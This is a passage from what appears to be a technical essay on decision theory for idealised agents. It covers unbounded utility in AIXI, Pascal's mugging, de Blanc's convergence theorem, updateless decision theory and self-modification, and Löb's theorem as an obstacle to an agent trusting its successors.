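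Simply removing the horizon can leave an agent with no reward at all. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that goes without reward for *r* cycles can then collect 1 in each of the next *r*² cycles. With a lifetime of 110 cycles, it should wait for 10 and collect 100. With 10,100 cycles, it should wait for 100 and collect 10,000. With an endless lifetime, it waits forever and collects nothing, like the machine that never stops building. Hutter points out that an agent that knew the rule from the start would do the same, so learning doesn't cause the problem.

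A learner can also ruin an endless future with a single mistake. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, where the reward is always 1, or to hell, where it is always 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must fail in one of them. He therefore proposes judging a learner by how often it chooses wrongly given its situation, so that choosing hell counts as one error rather than an endless series of losses.

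### Pascal's mugging

Short programs can describe enormous numbers. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³ = 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The title refers to Pascal's wager, which concerns an infinite reward, but every quantity in the mugging is finite.

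The threat is extremely improbable, since it requires our world to be a simulation and the stranger to be in touch with whoever runs it. But its probability falls more slowly than the number of victims grows. Suppose that the same threat with 3↑3 victims has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and that each further arrow halves the probability. The expected number of deaths is then 2 × 10⁻²⁹ with one arrow and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with two. With three arrows, the number of victims is a tower of exponents so large that dividing it by 2¹⁰² makes no noticeable difference.

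One reader of the essay asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely than paying. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would explain. The threat would have no effect only if the deaths were exactly as likely whether the agent paid or refused, because the agent multiplies any difference in probability by 3↑↑↑↑3. A further objection was that anyone who pays will attract more muggers. This is a good reason for a person to refuse, but in the agent's calculation a few dollars per mugger are negligible compared with so many lives.

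Yudkowsky would not pay either, and he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why. He worried that a machine built on Solomonoff's method would not dismiss the stranger as people instinctively do. The problem would arise even without a stranger, since the machine already considers every program that describes a threat or promise of this kind.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky, showed that it affects every option at once. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the output. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, no number that it has not yet tried has a finite expected utility. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent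 that acts and perceives again and again. The later theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. A program can also work out, from the environment's description, a positive number that this probability does not fall below. AIXI's weights meet this condition, because the program only has to count bits.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and every complete history has a finite utility.
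- Utility is computably unbounded. For any number, some finite series of perceptions, continuing those the agent has already had, guarantees a utility above that number whatever happens next, and a program can find such a series.

The doubling machine with a single production run meets the last two conditions if it counts the units it perceives. Once it has perceived 1,000 lasting units, its utility is at least 1,000. The proof goes as follows.

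1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run each of them on the input 0. Some stop and output a number, and others run forever. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any program up to number *n* outputs. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, *B* is not computable.

2. For any computable function *f*, *B*(*n*) is greater than *f*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*. Suppose this happened only finitely often. We could then add a constant *c* so that *f*(*n*) + *c* was greater than *B*(*n*) for every *n*. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can make use of its own number, so there is a program, number *m*, that outputs *f*(*m*) + *c*. But *B*(*m*) is at least as large as the output of program *m*, and we assumed that it was smaller.

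3. Turn each program *k* that stops into an environment. The environment runs program *k* to get a number *N* and finds a series of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least *N*, beginning with everything the agent has perceived so far. It shows the agent this series, whatever the agent does, and then repeats one fixed perception forever.

4. Translating program *k* into its environment is a mechanical task, so a program can also compute a lower bound on the environment's probability. Let 1/*r*(*n*) be the lowest of these bounds for programs 0 to *n*. Then *r* is a computable function.

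5. By step 2, *B*(*n*) is greater than *r*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*. In each case, the program that outputs *B*(*n*) yields an environment with a utility of at least *B*(*n*) and a probability of at least 1/*r*(*n*). Its utility multiplied by its probability is therefore at least 1. Since *B*(*n*) grows without limit and each environment's utility is finite, infinitely many different environments contribute at least 1.

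6. All these environments agree with what the agent has observed, so its observations cannot have lowered their probabilities.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot be finite, so if utility is never negative, every policy has infinite expected utility. If utility is instead computably unbounded from below as well as from above, infinitely many other terms are −1 or less, and the sum has no value.

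The problem remains if we compare policies through their differences, as relative expectation theory does. This cancels the environments in the proof, which ignore what the agent does and so contribute equally to every policy. But we can also build environments that show the valuable series only if the agent's next action is to pull the lever. By the same argument, pulling the lever is better by at least 1 in infinitely many of these. Pressing the button is better by at least 1 in infinitely many others, so the sum of the differences has no value.

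### Four possible ways out

De Blanc lists four changes that would avoid the result. The simplest is to put a ceiling on utility, which makes every expected utility finite but has the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas describe. A high ceiling also leaves the agent vulnerable to muggers. If the utility of *n* units is 1 − 2^(−*n*/*N*), an agent that gives away its first five units loses about 3.5/*N* in utility, and no promise can be worth more than 1. When *N* is a million, a mugger who promises enough succeeds if the agent thinks the probability that he will keep his promise is above about 3.5 in a million. When *N* is 10³⁰, that probability only has to be above about 3.5 in 10³⁰.

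An uncomputable utility function can also escape the theorem. De Blanc's example is an agent that values complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces its perceptions. This utility is unbounded, but he notes that its expected value is finite. That is correct for the probabilities in his example, which give the program numbered *i* a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. AIXI's weights fall much more slowly, because there are about 2ˡ programs of *l* bits, and they make the expected value infinite. Some perception sequences consist of a number with *k* binary digits followed by zeros forever. Under AIXI's weights, their combined probability is at least proportional to 1/*k*², and most of them have a complexity of about *k* or more. They therefore add at least something proportional to 1/*k* to the expected value, and the sum over all *k* is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.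 A machine that counts units has a computable goal, so it cannot escape the theorem this way.

De Blanc's third suggestion is to consider fewer environments, but we could instead keep them all and lower the probability of some. Yudkowsky discusses penalising programs that take a long time to run. Simulating *n* people takes at least *n* steps, so dividing each program's weight by its running time would offset the size of the mugger's threat. The penalty also breaks the theorem's first assumption. If the new weights had a computable lower bound, we could use it to calculate how long to wait for a program before concluding that it will never produce anything, and no program can calculate that in general.

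Yudkowsky calls the penalty a "hack" and doubts that it leads to true beliefs. It would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes less computation than real galaxies. Excluding worlds that need a lot of computation altogether would be worse, because if the doubling machine gave no probability to worlds with room for unlimited growth, it could never learn that it was in one.

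### Caring about the world itself

The remaining way to avoid the theorem is to make utility depend on the world instead of on perceptions. De Blanc thought reliance on perceptions might be the most questionable assumption in his paper. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. If a machine's utility depends on the real number of units, a faulty counter that shows a high number does not increase it. The theorem does not cover such a machine, and de Blanc left open whether his argument could be extended to it.

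The argument extends if we adjust two assumptions. The machine's hypotheses now have to describe whole worlds, because two worlds can produce the same perceptions but contain different numbers of units. Suppose the machine gives every computable world a positive probability with a computable lower bound. Suppose also that for any number *N* we can mechanically construct a world that fits the machine's observations and that the machine would count as containing at least *N* units. If we replace the environments in step 3 with these worlds, infinitely many of them again contribute at least 1 to the expected utility of every policy. The problem is worse than before in one respect, because the units may be in places the machine will never see.

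The second condition is the easier one to question, because it depends on what the machine counts as a unit. A program that simulates a world doesn't label its units, so the machine needs a rule for recognising them in any program. Even a strict rule that accepted only objects made of particular atoms in a space like ours would still count units in worlds with our physics and more room. The condition fails only if no computable world contains more than some fixed number of units, which would put a ceiling on utility, or if no mechanical method can find the worlds that contain more. The latter seems unlikely for something as simple as counting paperclips. Caring about real units therefore gives the machine a better goal but probably doesn't make its expected utility finite.

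### Histories that end

AIXI's expected values are finite only because its rewards are limited, and a fixed reward signal is a narrow kind of goal. Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI pursue any utility function over histories that is continuous, since continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Their framework includes agents that seek knowledge for its own sake. It excludes the doubling machine's goal, because continuity here implies an upper limit on utility.

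The generalisation reveals a problem that was not apparent with sums of rewards. Some programs produce a few perceptions and then either stop or run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI cannot leave them out.

Suppose the programs that fit the history so far have a total weight of 0.5. Those that predict a red light next have a weight of 0.2, those that predict a green light have 0.2, and those that predict nothing further have 0.1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that such a weight represents the probability that the whole sequence begins in a certain way. If every sequence continued, the weights for red and green would add up to 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing 0.1.

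On the first and usual interpretation, the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. The history ends there, unfinished, and the utility function has to assign it a value. On the second, the missing probability represents ignorance. The programs have failed to predict what comes next, and the agent's beliefs allow any distribution of the missing 0.1 over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by the worst of these distributions, using the Choquet integral.

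In their example, an agent can choose action 1 or action 2 at each step, and its reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe. Each choice of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

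If missing probability means ignorance, the ranking reverses. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst outcome after a failed prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3. A third treatment, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores the programs that make no prediction and scales up the weights of the others.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
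|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignored, with the rest scaled up | 1 | 2 |

The worst-case method can be fragile. In the third row, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards halves the value of the risky policy, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first and third rows agree in general, because if 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward, which is equivalent to death.

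### What this means for a goal that is never complete

The two interpretations agree for a machine whose units can't be destroyed, because the machine keeps the units it has made and gains no more, whether it dies or the worst continuation follows. They differ if the units can be destroyed. If the history ends after the machine has made a thousand units, a natural utility function still counts them. But the worst continuation destroys them all, so under the ignorance interpretation the missing probability contributes nothing, however many units the machine has made.

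The interpretations also differ if we score the machine by how far it falls short of its goal. Suppose it receives −1 at every step until it completes a goal that can never be completed. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, continuing forever is worth −1 and dying immediately is worth 0. If missing probability means death, the machine should therefore try to die. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter that found such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. On the worst-case interpretation, the machine gains nothing by trying to die, because the missing probability is assigned to futures with −1 at every step.

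The death interpretation also makes the zero point of the reward scale matter. In the example with two actions, subtracting 3 from every reward changes the values of the policies from 1 and 2/3 to −2 and −1/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one. Adding the same number to every utility never changed the best choice for the walker with the umbrella, but adding a positive number to every reward favours longer histories because they contain more rewards.

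Neither interpretation helps with an unbounded goal. The environments in de Blanc's proof produce perceptions forever, so they have no missing probability to interpret.

The worst-case method has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, another program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. Its estimates rise towards the true value, but it gives no bound on how far away they still are. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative, because further computation may reveal more losses and lower an estimate. The result does not by itself make the best policy easier to find. The worst-case method also still separates AIXI from its environment, because AIXI is uncomputable and so none of the computable worlds it considers contains AIXI itself.

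Wyeth and Hutter do not choose between the interpretations. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop predicting when an agent is likely to die. They acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

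## Decision theories for agents inside their world

When an agent is part of its world, its choices can be evidence about that world. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way of putting off work and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. An embedded agent has to decide whether to use the probabilities it has now or the ones it would have if it knew what it was about to do.

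### Predictors, copies and self-modification

Causal decision theory uses the agent's present probabilities for everything the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory uses the probabilities given that the agent performs the act. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

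Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from the opaque box alone and $11,000 from both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that taking both always gives $1,000 more, so it takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty. Everitt and colleagues point out that the predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high. With these sums, the theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

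Evidential theory gives the wrong answer in other cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence that the person is already infected, so an evidential agent does not pet the kitten.

A different difficulty arises when a program plays against a copy of itself. The two must choose alike, but the connection between their choices is logical rather than causal, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal graphs they use for both theories leave it out.

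An embedded agent may also be able to change itself. In one variation of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent would otherwise take both boxes, but it will pay to stop itself if it can sign before the prediction. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, so a reliable predictor puts in the million and the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000.

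### Planning with a fixed lifetime

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. Causal theory has one natural extension and evidential theory has two. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. Suppose a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor, but the policy-evidential agent doesn't, because it knows that it would not pet a kitten and takes this as a sign that it is healthy.

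In all three theories, the agent has a fixed lifetime of *m* steps and cares only about the total utility over those steps, which keeps the total finite. Everitt and colleagues mention discounting as the usual alternative but do not discuss continuity at infinity, so readers can only infer from their definitions whether discounting could replace the fixed lifetime.

The theorem that guarantees a best policy under continuity applies to the action-evidential and causal theories. At each step, both assign a definite probability to each possible percept, given the history and the next act, just as an ordinary environment does, and there are finitely many acts and percepts.

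For the policy-evidential theory, continuity is not enough. The agent's model of itself must always leave some chance that it will depart from its plan. If it has a 90% chance of keeping to the plan at each step, its chance of doing so for 100 steps is about 0.00003, and its chance of doing so forever is zero. We cannot condition in the usual way on an event of probability zero, so Everitt and colleagues avoid endless policies.

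If we condition on longer and longer parts of the plan, the results may never settle. Suppose the agent has a hidden trait with probability 1/2. With the trait it presses the left button 60% of the time, and without it 40% of the time. Its plan is to press left once, then right ten times, then left a hundred times, and so on. Given the first step, the probability of the trait is 60%. Given the first 11 steps it is 2.5%, given the first 111 it is almost 100%, and it keeps swinging. If the only reward comes at the first step and depends on the trait, that reward has no definite expected value, even though nothing after the first step matters to the agent.

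### Two versions of updateless decision theory

An updateless agent doesn't need to buy contracts, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent. Any part of the world that runs the agent, or an equivalent program, on the same input gets the same output. The agent should therefore choose the output that would make the world as a whole go best. This reasoning covers copies of the agent and predictors that simulate it.

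*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates updateless decision theory with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, so causal and evidential agents refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, so an updateless agent pays.

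Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately. For a given observation, the agent uses its initial beliefs to calculate the expected utility of each available action, assuming that it responds to this observation with that action. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Dai noticed that this can go wrong when the payoff depends on a combination of responses. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other response is green with probability *p*, regardless of its present choice, then pressing green is worth 10*p* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *p*). Red looks better whenever *p* is below 1/3, so an agent that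 initially expects to press red can press it twice and get $5 instead of $10. If the agent were not told which occasion it was facing, both choices would be the same response to the same observation, and it would press green.

UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, compares whole policies. In this example, the agent presses green or red on two occasions, so there are four policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times.

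McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions as formulas. His formula for UDT 1.1 picks a policy with the maximum expected utility, but he gives no condition to ensure that a maximum exists, and none exists for the doubling machine with a single production run. The formula also adds up utilities over complete sequences of histories, one history for each program the agent cares about. If there are infinitely many programs, and their results look to the agent like independent coin tosses, every complete sequence has probability zero and we would need an integral instead of a sum. Dai's proposal makes such cases normal, since he suggests a general theory should by default allow for every mathematical structure being real.

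### Why an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would want to change how it will respond later. In their model, a self-modifying action fixes the agent's responses to certain other observations. Every such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves those responses unchanged. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to do so. To find the effective version of a policy, we replace each self-modifying action with its double and change the policy to include the responses that action would have fixed.

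The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes **policy fairness**, which means that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Expected utility can depend on what the agent does, but not on how it comes to do it. Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective version of any such policy contains no self-modification and is exactly as good.

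Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A single calculation fixes every response, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. But a capable agent cannot work out all its responses in advance, so it has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

The second theorem therefore concerns UDT 1.0. It adds a condition called **policy coordination**. Under this condition, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good on its own as the agent's actual response. The proof has three steps.

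1. By fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself.

2. By coordination, each response in the effective version looks at least as good as the agent's actual response to the same observation.

3. None of the responses in the effective version is self-modifying, so no self-modifying action can be strictly better than all the alternatives.

An agent that expects to press red twice violates the coordination assumption, because pressing green twice is better but each single press of green looks worse. If it could press green and also modify itself to press green the other time, it would gain $5.

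Demski and colleagues admit that they rely too heavily on coordination here, since assuming it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A third theorem lets the agent reason about its later choice, knowing that it will follow UDT 1.0 but not which action this will lead to. A self-modifying action can fix only one other response, and cannot force a further self-modification. Fixing a response can at most achieve the value of the best pair of actions, so the agent gains nothing by it if it expects its later choice to achieve that value anyway.

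This expectation is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem still requires a form of coordination, in which the agent expects the response that is best on its own to belong to the best pair.

### Where continuity can replace finiteness

*Understanding Trust* does not mention continuity at infinity, so how far it would help is again a matter of inference.

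The usual form of continuity is too weak to guarantee that an updateless agent has a best policy. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy and, on the first day, pays the agent whatever that policy would earn in the button problem. This is 1 − 1/*n* if the policy first presses the button on day *n*, and nothing if it never does. Later events cannot change the total, so the usual continuity condition holds, but there is no best policy. The theorem on best policies assumes an environment that responds only to what the agent has done so far, but this predictor responds to what the agent would do at any time in the future.

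We therefore need the stronger condition that changes to sufficiently late responses can alter expected utility only by an arbitrarily small amount. This condition holds if utility is continuous at infinity and every predictor looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, as any predictor with limited time must.

With this stronger condition, continuity can replace two of the finiteness assumptions. One concerns how the agent represents its policy. Demski and colleagues note that writing a policy out as a table makes sense only if there are finitely many observations, and they prefer UDT 1.0 partly because it never has to consider an infinite policy as a whole. Under the stronger condition, a table for the first *n* steps is enough to come as close to the best policy as we like. This helps only in principle, because even with two actions and two possible signals at each step, a table for ten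 steps has 2,046 entries and can be filled in about 10⁶¹⁶ ways.

The other assumption is that chains of self-modification must settle. One self-modifying action may force another, which forces a third, and Demski and colleagues exclude problems in which such a chain never leads to a definite policy. If a chain keeps returning to the same response and changing it, there is no definite policy, whatever we assume about utility. But if each day's action changes only the next day's response, every response eventually settles, even if the chain is endless. If we assume only that replacing one self-modification leaves expected utility unchanged, we need the stronger continuity condition to extend this to the whole endless chain. Without it, a predictor could pay every agent whose policy contains at least one self-modification. Removing one of infinitely many self-modifications would never affect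 the payment, but removing them all would.

Continuity cannot replace policy coordination, which already fails in the problem with the two buttons. An endless future without continuity adds new ways for coordination to fail. Suppose the doubling machine knows that its policy is to produce at step 10 and build at every other step. Before step 10, building looks best. At step 10, producing looks best, because building would mean never producing. After step 10, the machine's responses make no difference. The policy therefore satisfies UDT 1.0 and yields 1,024 units. A policy of producing only at some other step would also satisfy UDT 1.0. But if the machine could build at step 10 and fix its response at step 11 to producing, it would make 2,048 units, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

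The theorem for UDT 1.1 holds without coordination, but it gives the machine very little guidance. No self-modifying policy is better than all the others, and no ordinary policy is either.

Learning agents also have difficulty with permanent changes. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will always have to restrict self-modification, because an agent that changes infinitely many of its later responses cannot observe all the consequences in a finite time. Continuity helps with part of this problem, because almost all the consequences that matter then arrive by some fixed date. But the agent still cannot go back and try the alternative, as in Hutter's example of a first action that leads permanently to heaven or hell.

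Another infinite regress concerns size instead of time. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even if it observes nothing new, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its complete state of belief as its observation. They start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. On any given day, the method assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all of that day's probabilities is longer than any of these, so the agent has no probability for what it is supposed to observe. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal adds rules for such long statements and rounds the probabilities, so that only finitely many belief states are possible each day. Continuity at infinity is irrelevant to this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a version of UDT 1.0 will work in this setting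 but have not proved it.

### AIXI as part of its world

The most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the entire history of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting either of them well. This makes joint AIXI a kind of action-evidential agent.

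Researchers had usually assumed without proof that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter test it in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite series of actions, joint AIXI's beliefs never settle on this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards approaches zero, while for ordinary AIXI this probability stays above a fixed positive number.

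Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because this result relies on an uncomputable series of actions that an adversary picks to defeat the learner. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a series. The failure also depends on the probability that goes missing when programs stop predicting. If joint AIXI scales up the remaining probabilities to fill the gap, it learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

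Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used a reflective oracle to include the agent in its own set of hypotheses. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in this borderline case.

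A version of AIXI with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle better and better. The approach's main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. The approach also does not protect an unbounded goal. The agent gives every ordinary computable world a positive probability, so de Blanc's argument should apply to it too.

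In the infra-Bayesian theory of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a hypothesis need not describe the whole world. It might, for instance, specify that every second digit in an endless series comes from a fair coin and leave the other digits entirely open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. The agent can therefore use partial knowledge of a world too large for it to model, including a world that contains the agent.

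An agent that always plans for the worst case must learn from observations carefully. Suppose the set contains two distributions, *A* and *B*, and the agent observes something that had a probability of 50% under *A* and 1% under *B*. If we only multiply each distribution by the probability it gave the observation, *B* gets so little weight that it nearly always yields the lowest value, and the agent plans for the distribution that its evidence counts against. The theory therefore also includes the utility the agent would have received if it had observed something else, weighted by the probability of that happening. Say this utility was 0.8, and let *x* be the utility the agent can still get. The totals are 0.4 + 0.5*x* for *A* and 0.792 + 0.01*x* for *B*, so *A* is the worst case whenever *x* is below 0.8, and the agent plans for it. With this rule, the agent also keeps to the plans it made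 at the start.

One critic asked why the agent should assume the worst when other rules might work equally well. Kosoy answered that assuming the worst provides a guarantee. If the true world fits one of the hypotheses, and the agent can learn which, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the utility that this hypothesis guarantees. But this is little help to an agent whose utility has no lower limit, because the parts of the world that the hypothesis leaves open might be arbitrarily bad.

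### Infinitely many copies

An agent in an infinite universe may share its choice with infinitely many others. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, finds it plausible on standard physics that each of us has infinitely many near-duplicates. He also finds it plausible that most of our actions have infinitely many good and bad effects, which would make any decision theory that adds up all the consequences unworkable.

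The effects one body can cause are probably still finite, as the essay *On infinite ethics* maintains. A causal agent can therefore treat its copies as part of the background, which cancels out when the agent compares two acts. An updateless agent cannot, because its choice determines what all its exact copies do.

Suppose each copy can give up one unit so that a neighbour gains three. A causal agent that cares about everyone equally calculates that giving is better by 2. An updateless agent calculates that it is better by 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is infinite. Both agents therefore prefer giving, and Meacham's method, which allows infinite differences, also ranks it higher. But an infinite advantage outweighs every finite one, however unlikely the infinite one is. Suppose a policy would cause a million deaths if the universe is finite and gain each copy a thousandth of a unit if it is infinite.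 An updateless agent that adds up value in this way, and assigns a probability of one in a billion to the infinite universe, must adopt the policy.

Other choices have no definite total. Copies that make the same observations can be in different surroundings. Suppose pressing a button adds three units to the surroundings of every second copy and removes two from those of each other copy. An agent that considers only its own press, and gives each case a probability of 1/2, expects to gain half a unit. If it considers all the copies together, the changes are +3, −2, +3, −2 and so on, and their sum depends on the order in which we add them.

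A ceiling on total utility does not solve this. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many good things whatever the agent does, so the total would reach the ceiling under every policy.

The average value per unit of space works better here than it did for ordinary acts, because a choice that determines what infinitely many copies do can change the average. If the two kinds of surroundings are evenly mixed, pressing the button raises the average by half a unit for each copy per unit of space. But the average still doesn't change when only finitely many copies face a choice.

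UDT 1.0 also treats near-duplicates differently from exact copies. If one near-duplicate remembers a slightly different breakfast, it has a different observation, so UDT 1.0 chooses its response separately. The near-duplicates can then fail to coordinate, as happened with the two button presses. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing all their responses at once. An agent with fixed-size memory has only finitely many possible observations, so its policy fits in a finite table even if it has infinitely many copies.

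## Relying on an endless line of successors

In an endless world, an agent may have infinitely many successors as well as infinitely many copies. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent it builds, that takes over its decisions. The doubling machine gets a new successor at each building step. A successor may know more or think faster than the agent, so the agent usually cannot predict what the successor will do. The agent needs some general reason to expect that the successor will choose well.

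Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 for agents that perform an action only after proving, from a fixed list of axioms, that it is good enough. These agents have trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as they do, even though proof seems to be the best reason one agent could have for trusting another.

### An agent that checks proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent has a fallback, which is a safe default such as doing nothing, and a suggester, which is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise uses the fallback. As long as everything that follows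 from the axioms is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, however unreliable the suggester is.

Suppose the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design, with a fallback at least as good as the present one. By inspecting the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action for which it has a valid proof. The agent must still infer that what the successor has proved is true. We made that inference when we judged the original design safe, but the agent cannot make it if its successor uses the same axioms.

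### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A theory, in logic, is a list of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Let *T* be any theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let *S* be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S* itself. Informally, the argument goes like this:

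1. A theory with arithmetic can describe its own proofs. We can therefore construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true".

2. *T* can show that if it proves *L*, it also proves *S*. Given a proof of *L*, it can verify that the proof exists, and *S* then follows from *L*.

3. Now suppose *T* also proves that *S* is true if *T* proves *S*. Together with step 2, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true". But that is *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.

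4. *T* can verify that it has proved *L*, so it proves *S*.

The argument does not require *S* to be true. One theory endorses another if, for every statement, it proves that if the other theory proves the statement, then the statement is true. A theory that endorsed itself would prove everything, including 0 = 1, so no consistent theory does. When *S* is a contradiction, we get Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

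Fallenstein and Soares show that self-endorsement would let their agent prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so it would approve anything. If the agent instead uses ordinary set theory, which is presumably consistent, it cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Until then, it stays as it is. According to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the unchanged machine might find a "proof" in favour of the best possible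 policy and adopt it.

### Seven rewrites

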